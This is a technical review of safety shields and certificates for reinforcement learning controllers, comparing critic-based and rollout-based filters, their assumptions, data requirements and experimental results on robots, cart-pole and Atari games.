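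Earlier verifiers passed the exact condition to general-purpose logic solvers, which are slow on large networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) instead encloses the network, its slope and the dynamics between linear functions on each small region. If the condition holds for the worst combination of these bounds, it holds for the network on that region. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and tries again. This method can verify larger networks than the solvers could. The proof assumes known dynamics without disturbances, so the guarantee may not hold under disturbances such as wind.

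### From a certificate to a backup critic

A supermartingale certificate V can serve as a backup critic. Multiplying V by 1 − p and capping the result at 1 gives an upper bound on the policy's risk from each state. If the dynamics are known, the shield can average this bound over the possible next states after a proposed action to get action values with σ = 0. The certificate must also cover what happens after the robot reaches its target. Žikelić and colleagues show that when safety is the only goal, the builder can leave the target set empty and then set the decrease ε to zero.

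Certifying the critic that reinforcement learning has already produced would be more convenient. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can work in principle. With a suitable reward, subtracting a policy's exact value function from a constant gives a certificate. The result requires the policy to meet its specification with probability 1, so it does not cover a policy with even a 1% risk of falling.

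The accuracy requirement is also strict. In one construction by Abate and colleagues, the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in a set of good states, which it reaches after at most H steps on average. Until then, the value rises by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step, which is 0.0037 for γ = 0.99 and H = 100. Values range up to 100, but errors above 0.0018 in a learned value function could hide this rise completely. Abate and colleagues tested their theorems on finite gridworlds, where they could solve for the values exactly.

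The grid method could also bound σ for a critic that does not reach zero, such as PROSH's. The verifier would compute the one-sided error at each grid point and add τK, where K is now the Lipschitz constant of that error. Suppose there are two state variables and one action variable, each between 0 and 1, and K is 21. If the largest error at the grid points is 0.004 and the builder wants σ ≤ 0.01, then τ can be at most 0.00029, which requires about 140 billion cells. At γ = 0.995, that bound on σ would certify a slack of 2. Refining only the difficult areas would reduce the work, but the action variables would still add dimensions because PROSH's condition covers every action.

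### Sampling the learned safe set

A learned Hamilton-Jacobi value can have the wrong sign, which misclassifies a state as safe or unsafe. When a system has too many variables to compute the value on a grid, the designer can shrink the learned safe set until sampled states support the claim that it is safe. Lin and Bansal (2023) develop this approach in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*.

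Suppose a drone's critic estimates, in metres, the smallest future clearance from obstacles. The builder draws 3,000 random states with an estimate of at least 0 and simulates the learned safe policy from each. Twelve runs end in a collision, and the highest estimate among their starting states is 0.3 metres. The corrected safe set contains only states with an estimate above 0.3 metres.

Scenario optimisation, a method for drawing conclusions from random constraints, bounds the remaining error. With 95% confidence, a new random state from the original set has at most a 0.1% chance of being unsafe but having an estimate above 0.3. If the corrected set keeps 40% of the original volume, up to 0.25% of the corrected set may be unsafe.

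A single outlier can force a large correction. If the other eleven failures all had estimates below 0.1, the builder could set the outlier aside and lower the cutoff to 0.1, which keeps more of the set. The bound on the remaining error then rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Lin and Bansal's methods make this trade-off between set size and error bound explicit.

Conformal prediction reaches a similar cutoff by ranking the sampled states. A new state is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so with 999 samples it ranks above all of them at most 0.1% of the time. That figure is an average over every set of samples the builder might have drawn. For the set actually drawn, the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence. Lin and Bansal prove that the common form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method, so neither gives a stronger guarantee from the same data.

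The number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables, and Lin and Bansal apply their methods to collision avoidance between several vehicles and to a rocket landing. But the guarantee covers only most states, while a shield needs it to hold in every state where it may have to hand over control. In a six-dimensional cube, a block that spans 30% of the range in each dimension fills only 0.07% of the volume. A sample could easily miss such a block, and the task policy may still steer toward it.

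Simulation has another limitation when the value is supposed to account for the worst disturbances. Each run needs a particular disturbance, and a learned adversary may not find the worst one. A run without a collision proves only that the drone survived the disturbance used in that run.

### What each certificate needs and covers

| Method | Assumptions | Certificate | Scale reached | What voids it |
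|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *Probabilistic Shielding* | Finite model with exact safety-relevant probabilities | Upper bound on risk in every state | More than 100,000 states | A wrong probability, or an unsafe state labelled safe |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *Robust Shielding* | Finite model; samples for every state and action; known transitions or a minimum probability | The same bound for the worst probabilities in the intervals, at 95% confidence | 4,950 states | A missing transition, or an environment that differs from the sampled one |
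| Badings and colleagues | Known dynamics and noise; bounded state space; Lipschitz constants | Proof for every starting state that a fixed policy reaches its target safely with the stated probability | Three variables in under 10 minutes; four within 90 minutes for half the seeds | Any change to the policy, or noise outside the model |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Known dynamics without disturbances; limited controls | Proof that some control keeps the system inside the certified set | Larger networks than logic solvers can handle | Disturbances, or a controller that does not choose the required control |
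| Lin and Bansal | Known dynamics for simulation; independent random states | Statistical limit on the unsafe share of the learned safe set | Several vehicles; a rocket landing | Retraining after the test, or a task policy that seeks out the unsafe share |

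## Checking the backup policy at run time

A critic's predictions are learned in advance, so they have to be accurate wherever the agent might go. A shield can instead check the backup policy at run time. Before each action, it simulates that action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action only if the simulated run ends in a set of states that the builder has already proved safe. This set can be small, such as the states in which a robot stands almost still, so certification methods that are too slow for the whole state space may be fast enough for it. However, the simulation needs a model of the dynamics, and if the agent has to learn that model, safety depends on the model's accuracy instead of the critic's.

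### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, applies this idea to systems with known dynamics and no randomness. Model predictive shielding (MPS) needs a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. A state is recoverable if the backup policy brings the system from there into the invariant set within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state. At every step:

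1. The shield simulates the task policy's proposed action.
2. From the predicted next state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated run reaches the invariant set safely, the shield executes the proposed action.
4. If the run enters an unsafe state, or N steps are not enough, the shield executes the backup policy's action.

The proof shows that the system is always in a recoverable state. The system starts in the invariant set, so its first state is recoverable. If the shield accepts an action, it has checked that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the action, the backup policy moves the system one step along a path that leads to the invariant set, and the rest of that path is still available. This holds for any task policy. The shield can abandon a simulation that takes too long, since rejecting an action is always safe.

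Bastani tested MPS on cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a hinged pole. The cart had to travel right at a target speed while the pole stayed within 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) of vertical. The backup policy used a neural network to bring the cart and pole to rest and a linear controller to hold them there. Only the linear controller needed a proof, because the shield simulates the neural network before relying on it.

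In runs of 200 steps, the same length as in training, the task policy was safe even without the shield, so the shield only reduced the distance the cart travelled. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A shield without the neural network was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the invariant set. Bastani computed that set from a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

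### Random environments

In a random environment, one simulated run shows only one of many possible futures. Statistical MPS, a 2021 extension by Bastani, Li and Xu, therefore samples many runs from a known random model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, point out how expensive this becomes. To confirm with 99% confidence that an action's risk is at most 0.0001, the shield needs about 46,000 runs before that action. (The paper prints the risk as 0.00001, which would require 460,000.)

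### Gaussian process shielding

When the dynamics are unknown, a learned dynamics model replaces the critic. It predicts the next state instead of the total future cost. This prediction is easier to test because every recorded transition contains the true next state, whereas a critic's training target includes one of the critic's own estimates. Low error on held-out transitions is therefore direct evidence that the model's one-step predictions are accurate, at least in states like the recorded ones.

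Goodall and Belardinelli use a Gaussian process for each state variable, a statistical model that gives every prediction a standard deviation, which is larger where data are scarce. The designer must supply a linear backup controller and a set that remains invariant under all permitted disturbances and sensor noise, so the method assumes more prior knowledge than the term "unknown dynamics" suggests. In the experiments, they derived the backup controllers from the simulators' own dynamics.

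To check an action, the shield predicts a normal distribution for the next state and then passes that distribution through the model once for each step of the backup controller. It draws an ellipsoid around each predicted mean, extending z standard deviations in every direction. All the ellipsoids must lie inside the safe set, and the last must also lie inside the invariant set. For cart-pole with a 20-step horizon, this calculation took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 sampled runs. Both are far too slow for a robot that acts 50 times a second.

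The lower bound on safety resembles RECREG's, but here the allowance εₜ for each accepted action covers the risk that the backup controller fails to return safely to the invariant set. The agent stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the allowances. Every run must start in the invariant set, where the backup controller has no risk, which excludes the slippery platform on which RECREG's bound failed. With εₜ = 0.0001, the bound is 98% for 200 steps and 90% for 1,000.

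The bound requires the Gaussian processes to be calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the true state and the predicted mean must be at most β times the total predicted variance, at every step of the horizon and for every permitted disturbance. The theorem also requires smooth dynamics and nearly normal state distributions. The shield's check does not use β, so a builder must show separately that z is large enough to cover the model's errors.

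The paper's default of z = 3.82 is too small even for a perfectly calibrated model. This value is meant to put 99.99% of the probability inside each ellipsoid, which is about right for one variable. With cart-pole's four variables, the ellipsoid contains only 99.4% of a normal distribution. The proof also requires the state to stay inside all 21 ellipsoids of a 20-step check, and a 0.01% chance of leaving each one can add up to 0.21%. Raising z to about 5.5 would correct both problems without extra computing time, but it would make the shield more cautious.

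The normal approximation is also doubtful in some tasks. Cart-pole passed most of the researchers' statistical tests, but the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed the test for symmetry at every step from the twelfth onwards. The measured asymmetry was small, but the guarantee concerns events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and small departures from a normal distribution can matter a great deal for events that rare.

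In all ten tasks, the shielded agents had a measured safety of 100% at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The table compares these agents on four of the tasks with MPS, which had the exact model and no noise, and with CPO, which limits only the average cost. Each entry gives the reward, with the measured safety in brackets.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | MPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
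| Cart-pole, moving right | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

Some violations occurred early in training, before the models were calibrated. In the Hopper task, the shield overrode the task policy at every step, and the robot earned its reward of 1,000 for staying upright. The shield's invariant set was tiny compared with the range of motion that hopping requires. The researchers had checked that set with 256 simulated runs per candidate, which does not prove that the set is invariant.

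### World models and the return of the critic

Gaussian processes need a lot of computation with more than about 20 state variables, which rules out camera images. A world model is a neural network that compresses each observation into a short code and predicts how the code will change. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) use a world model to simulate 512 runs of 15 steps before each action. RECREG's version for large environments also relies on such simulated runs.

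Unlike in MPS, the simulated runs follow the task policy throughout. The shield therefore checks whether the task policy is heading for a violation, not whether the backup policy could still prevent one. If fewer than 99% of the runs count as safe, a learned backup policy takes over, but by then a violation may be unavoidable.

The runs also cannot show dangers beyond their last step. In the paper's example, a conveyor belt carries a robot into acid, and a short simulation ends while the robot is still on the belt but can no longer escape. The shield therefore adds a critic's estimate of later costs to the end of each run, which is meant to extend the horizon to 30 steps, or two seconds of play.

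This brings back some of the critic's problems. Its training target uses the smaller of two cost estimates, which favours underestimation. The rule for counting runs also discards information, because a run counts as unsafe only if its estimated cost reaches 97% of the cost of a violation. Suppose all 512 runs end in a state from which the task policy has a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards. An exact critic would estimate the future cost at about half the cost of a violation, so all 512 runs would count as safe. The critic therefore extends the horizon only for violations that are almost certain. Averaging the estimated costs over the runs would account for the 50% risk.

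The shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault and fell in Seaquest. Each result comes from a single training run. The paper's statistical guarantee covers only sampling error and assumes that the world model is exact.

### How model error grows over the horizon

Suppose a learned model misjudges a robot's position by 1 millimetre per step, always in the same direction. Existing deviations also change from step to step. Under the backup policy, each one is multiplied by a factor L, so after N steps the prediction is off by

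1 + L + L² + … + Lᴺ⁻¹ millimetres.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 mm | 20 mm | 57 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

The shield must keep the simulated path at least this far from every obstacle. If the backup policy steadily reduces deviations, a margin of 10 millimetres is enough for any horizon. If it amplifies them by 10% per step, the prediction becomes useless well before step 100, even with an equally accurate model.

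The PROSH bound multiplies the critic's error by a similar factor, 1/(1 − γ). In a rollout, the factor depends on the backup policy instead, so a policy that settles the system quickly makes the same model more useful. The shield also measures the true state before each new check, which resets the prediction error. But a single wrong approval can still take the system to a state from which the backup policy cannot recover.

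The horizon must be long enough for the backup policy to finish its manoeuvre. With a horizon of 100 steps and 50 checks a second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in time only from speeds up to 16 metres per second. At much higher speeds, MPS would reject every action, which is restrictive but not dangerous.

The danger comes from leaving out the final safe set. In simulations in *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a shield that required the run to end in such a set prevented every failure at every horizon tested, but it intervened more often when the horizon was short. A version that only required the run to avoid failure within the horizon did worse than the unshielded task policy at short horizons.

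The robot must also be able to stay in the final set. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested this with a four-legged robot that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it there but left it at risk of falling on landing or while regaining its balance.

### Critic filters and rollout filters compared

In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) provide the cleanest comparison of safety filters, because their filters share the same trained networks. They trained a backup policy against an adversary that chooses harmful disturbances, along with a critic that estimates the worst-case safety margin. The test system was a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true worst case on a grid.

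The critic filter intervened when the critic's value was negative. A direct rollout filter simulated the backup policy against the learned adversary. A robust rollout filter computed a region containing every state that any permitted disturbance could produce, and required the whole region to avoid collisions for 50 steps. Each filter was tested against the true worst-case disturbance from 395 starting states where the backup policy could keep the car safe but the task policy alone could not.

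The gameplay filter of Nguyen and colleagues applies direct rollouts to real four-legged robots, whose models have 36 state variables. It hands control to the task policy only if one simulated run against the learned adversary ends in a stable stance. The table gives the share of runs without a failure.

| Test | Critic filter | Rollout filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 94% | 99% direct, 100% robust |
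| Simulated car, critic threshold raised to 0.05 | 100% | – |
| Real robot, people tugging at it | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Real robot, uneven ground absent from training | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the part of the car's state space that Hsu and colleagues plotted, the critic wrongly rated 1.4% of states as safe, but its filter failed in 6% of runs. This is probably because a shielded task policy keeps pushing the car towards the edge of the safe set, where most of the wrong ratings lie. Raising the threshold solved the problem in this test, and the critic filter then intervened about as often as the robust rollout. However, the threshold was found by trial, whereas the robust rollout comes with a proof of safety for the next 51 steps, or for unlimited time if every run must end in an invariant set.

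Direct rollouts can also wrongly predict safety, because the learned adversary may miss the worst disturbance. The simulated run predicted safety for 12% of the states where the backup policy fails in the worst case. Robust rollouts avoid this error but can be very cautious. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the earlier robust filter intervened five times as often as an ideal one.

The results on the real robot are weaker evidence. With ten runs per filter, a difference as large as 7 against 4 would arise by chance more than a third of the time, and one as large as 10 against 5 only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not reproduce identical conditions for each filter. The tug counts also favor the gameplay filter. Among tugs of up to about 55 newtons (10% above the force used in training), the robot withstood 33 of 35 with the gameplay filter and 10 of 15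 with the critic filter.

A critic filter needs one network evaluation per decision, while a rollout needs a simulation of the whole horizon. If the simulation takes several control steps, the gameplay filter decides only once every few steps, and the robot follows the previous decision until then. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines the two approaches in a filter for robots that compete with each other. The filter keeps a learned critic and backup policy but also simulates the opponent's worst action.

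### Monitoring the shield in use

Neither kind of filter detects all its own errors, so the operator needs a record of what the shield does. The simplest signal is the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the shield overrides the task policy. A sudden rise can mean that the environment has changed or that the task policy is proposing riskier actions. A fall can mean either that the task policy has learned to propose safer actions or that it has found dangerous actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

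A filter's intervention rate alone is weak evidence of its safety. The critic filter had more failures than the gameplay filter in both tests, though it intervened less often in the tugging test (10% of steps, compared with 17%) and more often on uneven ground (22%, compared with 19%).

A second signal is the gap between predicted and realised cost. Whenever the backup policy takes over, the software can save the critic's prediction and compare it with the discounted cost that follows. This works only while the backup policy stays in control. If the task policy resumes after ten steps, the software has to use the critic again to estimate the remaining cost, and that estimate may contain the same error. The comparison also misses harm that the cost sensor doesn't record, and rare disasters may not appear in the logs for a long time. If the shield has a dynamics model, the software can compare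 the predicted next state with the measured one at every step, which reveals model errors much sooner.

A PROSH shield offers a third signal, budget drift. At step t, the software adds the discounted cost so far to γᵗ times the remaining budget. If the one-sided Bellman error is zero, the average of this sum over many runs should never exceed the starting budget. In the earlier example with two actions and Δ = 0.025, the agent incurs a cost of 0.05 at every step while its budget stays at 0.025. After 100 steps the sum is 3.96, about 158 times the starting budget, even though the shield has approved every action.

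A single run can exceed its starting budget through bad luck, so the operator should average over many runs. The signal can also come too late. If the critic assigns no cost to stepping onto a bridge or crossing it, the sum stays flat until the bridge collapses.

The fourth signal is a score for how much the current state differs from the training data. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process can serve as this score. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses such a score while training a safety filter, and cuts off simulated runs once the score passes a threshold. At run time, a shield could reject the proposed action when the score passes a threshold. The score should cover the action as well as the state, since the outcome of an unfamiliar action in a familiar state can be just as hard to predict.

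A low novelty score does not mean that the critic or model is right. If a robot has crossed a ledge 20 times without falling, the ledge is familiar, even if each crossing carries a 10% risk of a fall. A faulty camera that keeps sending an old image also produces familiar input. Unfamiliar states, in turn, can be harmless. If an alarm stops the robot for every new shadow, operators may raise the threshold until the alarm no longer detects real danger.

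## Judging whether the accuracy is realistic in a given environment

PROSH's guarantee is only useful if the critic's error Δ becomes small. At a cost discount factor of 0.995, an error of 0.025 allows the expected cost to exceed the budget by 10. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues defend the assumption that the error vanishes by pointing to tabular Q-learning, over-parameterised neural networks, and fitted Q-evaluation on a growing dataset. None of these provides a usable error figure for a neural network critic partway through training, so a builder has to judge from the environment whether the critic can become accurate enough.

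### The three grounds for a vanishing error

In tabular Q-learning, the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1. Because the table is finite, its largest error also goes to zero, which is the convergence the PROSH bound needs. The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

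The first requirement conflicts with safety, because an agent that crosses the ledge fast infinitely often also falls infinitely often. A threshold shield prevents this by blocking the fast crossing, but the critic's value for that crossing then stops improving. PROSH blocks less, because mixing in the backup action still leaves every proposed action some probability as long as the budget is above the estimated unavoidable cost. Once the budget drops to that minimum, the agent can take only the actions with the lowest cost according to the critic. The missing data don't reduce safety if the critic overestimates the cost of the untried actions, but the theorem no longer applies to those actions.

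Software also tends not to meet the second requirement. For their tabular experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli list learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1 but no schedule for reducing them. With a fixed rate of 0.05, the estimate for an action that fails 1% of the time never stops fluctuating, and its standard deviation of about 0.016 is larger than the risk itself.

For neural networks, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require that the optimiser drive the training error to zero and that the network stay close to its initial weights. They cite two papers. The first, FLAMBE (2020), concerns low-rank decision processes, where a small set of features determines the transition probabilities. That is a strong assumption about the environment, and a different subject from the convergence of deep Q-learning. The second is listed as "Bellman Error is a Good Proxy for Value Error", from ICML 2021. A search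 for that title did not find the paper, so a builder should find it in the proceedings before relying on it. The title also conflicts with the finding of Fujimoto and colleagues that a critic can have no Bellman error on incomplete data and still be wrong by any amount.

PROSH's networks probably do not meet the conditions. "Over-parameterised" usually means that a network has more adjustable weights than training examples. PROSH's critic has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, with 120,000 weights between them and fewer for the inputs and outputs. But the agent stores every transition, so it has a million training examples after a million steps. In a random environment, zero training error would also be undesirable. If one recorded crossing ended in a fall, the network would have to assign that exact situation a cost of 1, although the true risk is 10%.

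Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the cost of one given policy, while Δ measures the distance to the lowest possible cost. This mismatch matters little for safety, because an exact critic for a fixed backup policy has no one-sided Bellman error. The PROSH paper refers to fitted Q-evaluation in the heading of this argument, but to fitted Q-iteration, which looks for the best policy, in the text.

The larger problem is that the generalisation bound cited in the paper limits only the average error on new data from the same source as the training data, and Δ can be large even when that average is small. The paper also describes the setting as "agnostic", meaning it does not assume that any available network can represent the correct values. The error then approaches that of the best available network, which may be well above zero.

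Even where the critic's error shrinks to zero, the stated rate of 1/√n is slow. At that rate, reducing the error from 2 to 0.025 would take 6,400 times as much data.

The conference version of PROSH shortens the whole argument to one sentence and leaves out the conditions for each case.

### Counting visits in small environments

In a small finite environment, a builder can work out in advance how much data is enough. Theorem 2 of RECREG gives the number of visits to each state-action pair after which the shield's risk estimates are reliable. Up to a constant factor, it is

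(H\*/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ).

Here H\* is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the tolerated error in its risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability that the estimates are wrong. With H\* = 10, ε′ = 0.01, |S| = 100, |A| = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 900 million visits per state-action pair.

The proof allows a better estimate because it includes the constants. Its inequality requires 157 million visits to each pair. The paper defines the distance between two probability distributions as half the sum of their absolute differences, and for this distance the standard inequality behind the proof requires only a quarter as many visits, or 39 million. Visiting all 400 pairs that often would take about 16 billion steps. A robot that takes 50 actions a second would need ten years, even if it visited all pairs equally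 often.

Most of this requirement comes from assuming that any action could lead to any of the 100 states. If the builder knows that each action has at most four possible results, such as the neighbouring cells of a grid, the requirement falls to 5.8 million visits per pair by the same reasoning.

A realistic tolerance, by contrast, increases the number of visits needed. The tolerance has to be smaller than the risk the shield allows in a single step, so 0.01 is generous. Reducing it to 0.00005, the even allowance per step in the earlier examples, multiplies the number of visits by 40,000, to about 1.6 trillion per pair if the possible results are unknown.

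Goodall and Belardinelli collected far less data than this in their experiments, so their results show how RECREG performs without the theorem's support. They ran each method with ten random seeds and measured the share of safe episodes among the last 100 of each training run. The table gives the results for four of their environments.

| Environment | States | Required safety | Model-free mode | Model-based mode |
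|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: keep a data buffer from running empty | 20 | 96% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| Bridge crossing, second version: avoid lava on slippery ground | 400 | 99% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Bomb gridworld: reach a medic in time after touching a bomb | 225 cells × 22 automaton states | 99% in the results, 97.5% in the description | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Mini Pacman: avoid a ghost | 8,124 | 99% | 89.4% | 98.4% |

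Goodall and Belardinelli report that deviations occur mainly in larger state spaces. In Mini Pacman, the clearest case, the model-free agent was caught in 10.6% of episodes, more than ten times the permitted share. The model-based agent came close to the required safety but earned an average reward of only 0.06, where 1 is the reward for collecting the food.

RECREG's exact mode, which uses the true transition probabilities, reached 99.7% safety and a reward of 0.995 in the same game. An agent can therefore be both safe and successful in this environment, and the shield's rule works there. The other two modes lacked accurate information about the risks. Mini Pacman has 40,620 state-action pairs, so a million steps would provide an average of only 25 visits to each.

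The inconsistent safety requirement for the bomb gridworld affects the conclusion. The model-free agent met a requirement of 97.5% but not one of 99%.

The model-based mode can also introduce its own errors. When it estimates risk by sampling simulated paths, the proof requires about 79 million paths per check for the listed tolerance of 0.0005 and failure probability of 0.0001. The paper lists 8,124 paths, which by the same formula is enough for a tolerance of only about 0.05.

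The automaton that tracks the rule is known exactly, so the software can learn more from each move by working out what would have happened from every automaton state and updating all of those entries. Without these "counterfactual experiences", the model-free mode learned slowly and had a low safety probability on the bomb gridworld. With them, the automaton no longer increases the amount of data needed, but the agent still has to visit the environment's own states.

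### Learning the probabilities while the shield is on

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies the common case in which the builder knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts transitions during training, and the software recomputes the shield from these counts every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if the agent could afterwards stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits those within one percentage point of the safest.

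The experiments covered five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each configuration 100 times. The failure probability of each final policy was computed from the true model, so these figures contain no sampling error from test episodes. In the "gravity" environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy of an unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of episodes. A shield that knew the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the adaptive shield reduced it to about 4%. The adaptive shield's remaining uncertainty lowered the reward to 8.3, compared with 19.9 for the fully informed shield.

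An aircraft that had to avoid another plane still failed in 8.3% of episodes. The other plane moved at random, so the agent needed more data than for a fixed obstacle. The shield mostly had to use the least unsafe actions. The 95% requirement also applies separately in each state. The shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so the risk over a whole episode can exceed 5% even with a perfect model.

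These results come from an estimator without a guarantee for finite data. Brorholt and colleagues also tested an estimator with such a guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, but its estimates sometimes stayed too imprecise for the shield to find any action that met the requirement. If an environment has 1,000 uncertain transitions, this second estimator needs about 50,000 visits to a state-action pair to estimate its probabilities to within 0.01 at the paper's confidence level of 90%.

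A shield that is too cautious can block the exploration that would reveal this. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, including actions the shield would block. Nothing limits the risk of these random actions. In most environments, the number of violations during training was about the same as with the fully informed shield, but this is an empirical result, not a guarantee. A builder who cannot accept unshielded actions has to get the missing data from a simulator or from the backup policy.

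Caution about unfamiliar actions can make the final policy less safe. The aircraft agent found an imperfect route early and collected more data on it. That route therefore seemed safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, and the shield later forced the agent to stay on it. Recomputing the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the aircraft's failure probability from 8.3% to 12.9%, perhaps because the shield then restricted the agent to a route based on less data. The gravity environment showed the opposite pattern, with no failures when the shield was recomputed every 250 episodes, but the average reward was negative.

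The lookahead mattered as much as the data in some environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes, as often as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, it never failed. A builder should therefore first estimate how long harm can take to appear, and then how much data the critic needs.

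The learned models also remained inaccurate on average. Most of the improvement came with the first update, after which the average error over all state-action pairs hardly changed, since the agent rarely visited many of them. Brorholt and colleagues regard this as acceptable, because learning every dangerous transition precisely would mean taking it often. Builders therefore have reason to aim for a small one-sided error instead of a small Δ, since the critic then needs to be accurate only where the agent goes, as long as it is pessimistic elsewhere.

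### PROSH in continuous control

When states are continuous, the builder can no longer count visits, so the evidence comes from experiments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested PROSH in six simulated environments, with three random seeds and a million steps per run. In two of them, a robot has to run as fast as possible but incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. In the "Circle" tasks, a vehicle has to drive around a circle without crossing boundaries, and in the "Goal" tasks, it has to reach a target without touching hazards. The vehicle is either "Point", which is simple, or "Car", which has two wheels that it must coordinate.

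The last column shows how fast the backup critic learns relative to the task policy. It is the ratio of their learning rates.

| Environment | Cost limit | Cost during training | Critic's relative learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout | 1 |
| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout | 2 |
| PointCircle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | 1 |
| CarCircle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | 6 |
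| PointGoal | 5 | Below the limit on average | 6 |
| CarGoal | 5 | Below the limit on average, above it when the standard deviation is added | 60 |

The text on PointGoal is inconsistent, since it also lists PROSH among the unsafe algorithms. PROSH was still much safer in the Goal tasks than every competitor except PPO-Saute, which stayed safe but earned almost no reward.

The order of difficulty is plausible. A running robot can slow down at any time, so the critic mainly has to learn that low speed has no cost. The Circle tasks have fixed boundaries. In the Goal tasks, the critic has to predict the cost of moving among several hazards, and a small change in their arrangement can make a safe path lead to a collision.

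Judging by the learning rates, the critic seems to have needed more help on the harder tasks. When the task policy changes slowly, the critic has more time to correct its estimates before the agent reaches new situations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose the rates separately for each environment, while the competing algorithms used a software library's default settings. On a real robot, finding suitable rates would require trial runs, and any violations in those runs would count too.

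None of these results measures Δ, and a low cost is compatible with a very inaccurate critic. If Δ were 1 in HalfCheetah, the theorem would guarantee nothing, but the robot could still keep its cost below 10, for instance if the critic mostly overestimated costs. Only an overrun would imply a minimum size for the error. For example, if the average discounted cost were 14 with a starting budget of 10, the one-sided Bellman error would have to be at least 0.02.

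The experiments also don't show how much of the safety came from the shield, because the five algorithms they compare with PROSH differ from it in other ways too. A more direct test would be to run PROSH with and without its shield, then repeat the shielded runs with a known error added to the critic. If increasing that error did not change the cost, the robot's safety would not depend on the accuracy that the theorem requires.

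Three seeds is also a small sample. Even if none of the three training runs exceeds the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would exceed it is 63%. The graphs in the conference version strengthen the results because they show "Episode Cost", presumably the plain sum, which is a stricter test than the discounted cost.

### Images and partial observation

A camera image rarely shows the complete state. Suppose two situations look identical, but the unavoidable cost is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A critic that receives only the image must give both the same value, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. More data cannot bring the error below 0.5 in both situations, and at γ = 0.995 the PROSH bound for an error of that size exceeds the largest possible cost.

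For a limit on expected cost, the builder can avoid this by treating everything the agent has seen and done so far as the state. If both situations are equally likely given that history, a value of 0.5 is exactly right and the theorem applies again. But the critic is then hard to make accurate for lack of data, because the agent almost never experiences the same history twice.

RECREG's version for images uses its world model to encode the history. In Seaquest, the world model also has to learn how far the agent has progressed towards breaking a rule, because the networks don't receive the automaton's state. Goodall and Belardinelli tested two rules with five random seeds. The first requires the submarine to avoid enemies, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. The second requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

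| Rule | Violation rate without a shield | Violation rate with RECREG | Score without a shield | Score with RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies, oxygen and divers | 0.053% | 0.044% | 2,440 | 3,140 |
| Surface within 30 steps | 0.179% | 0.025% | 2,440 | 2,700 |

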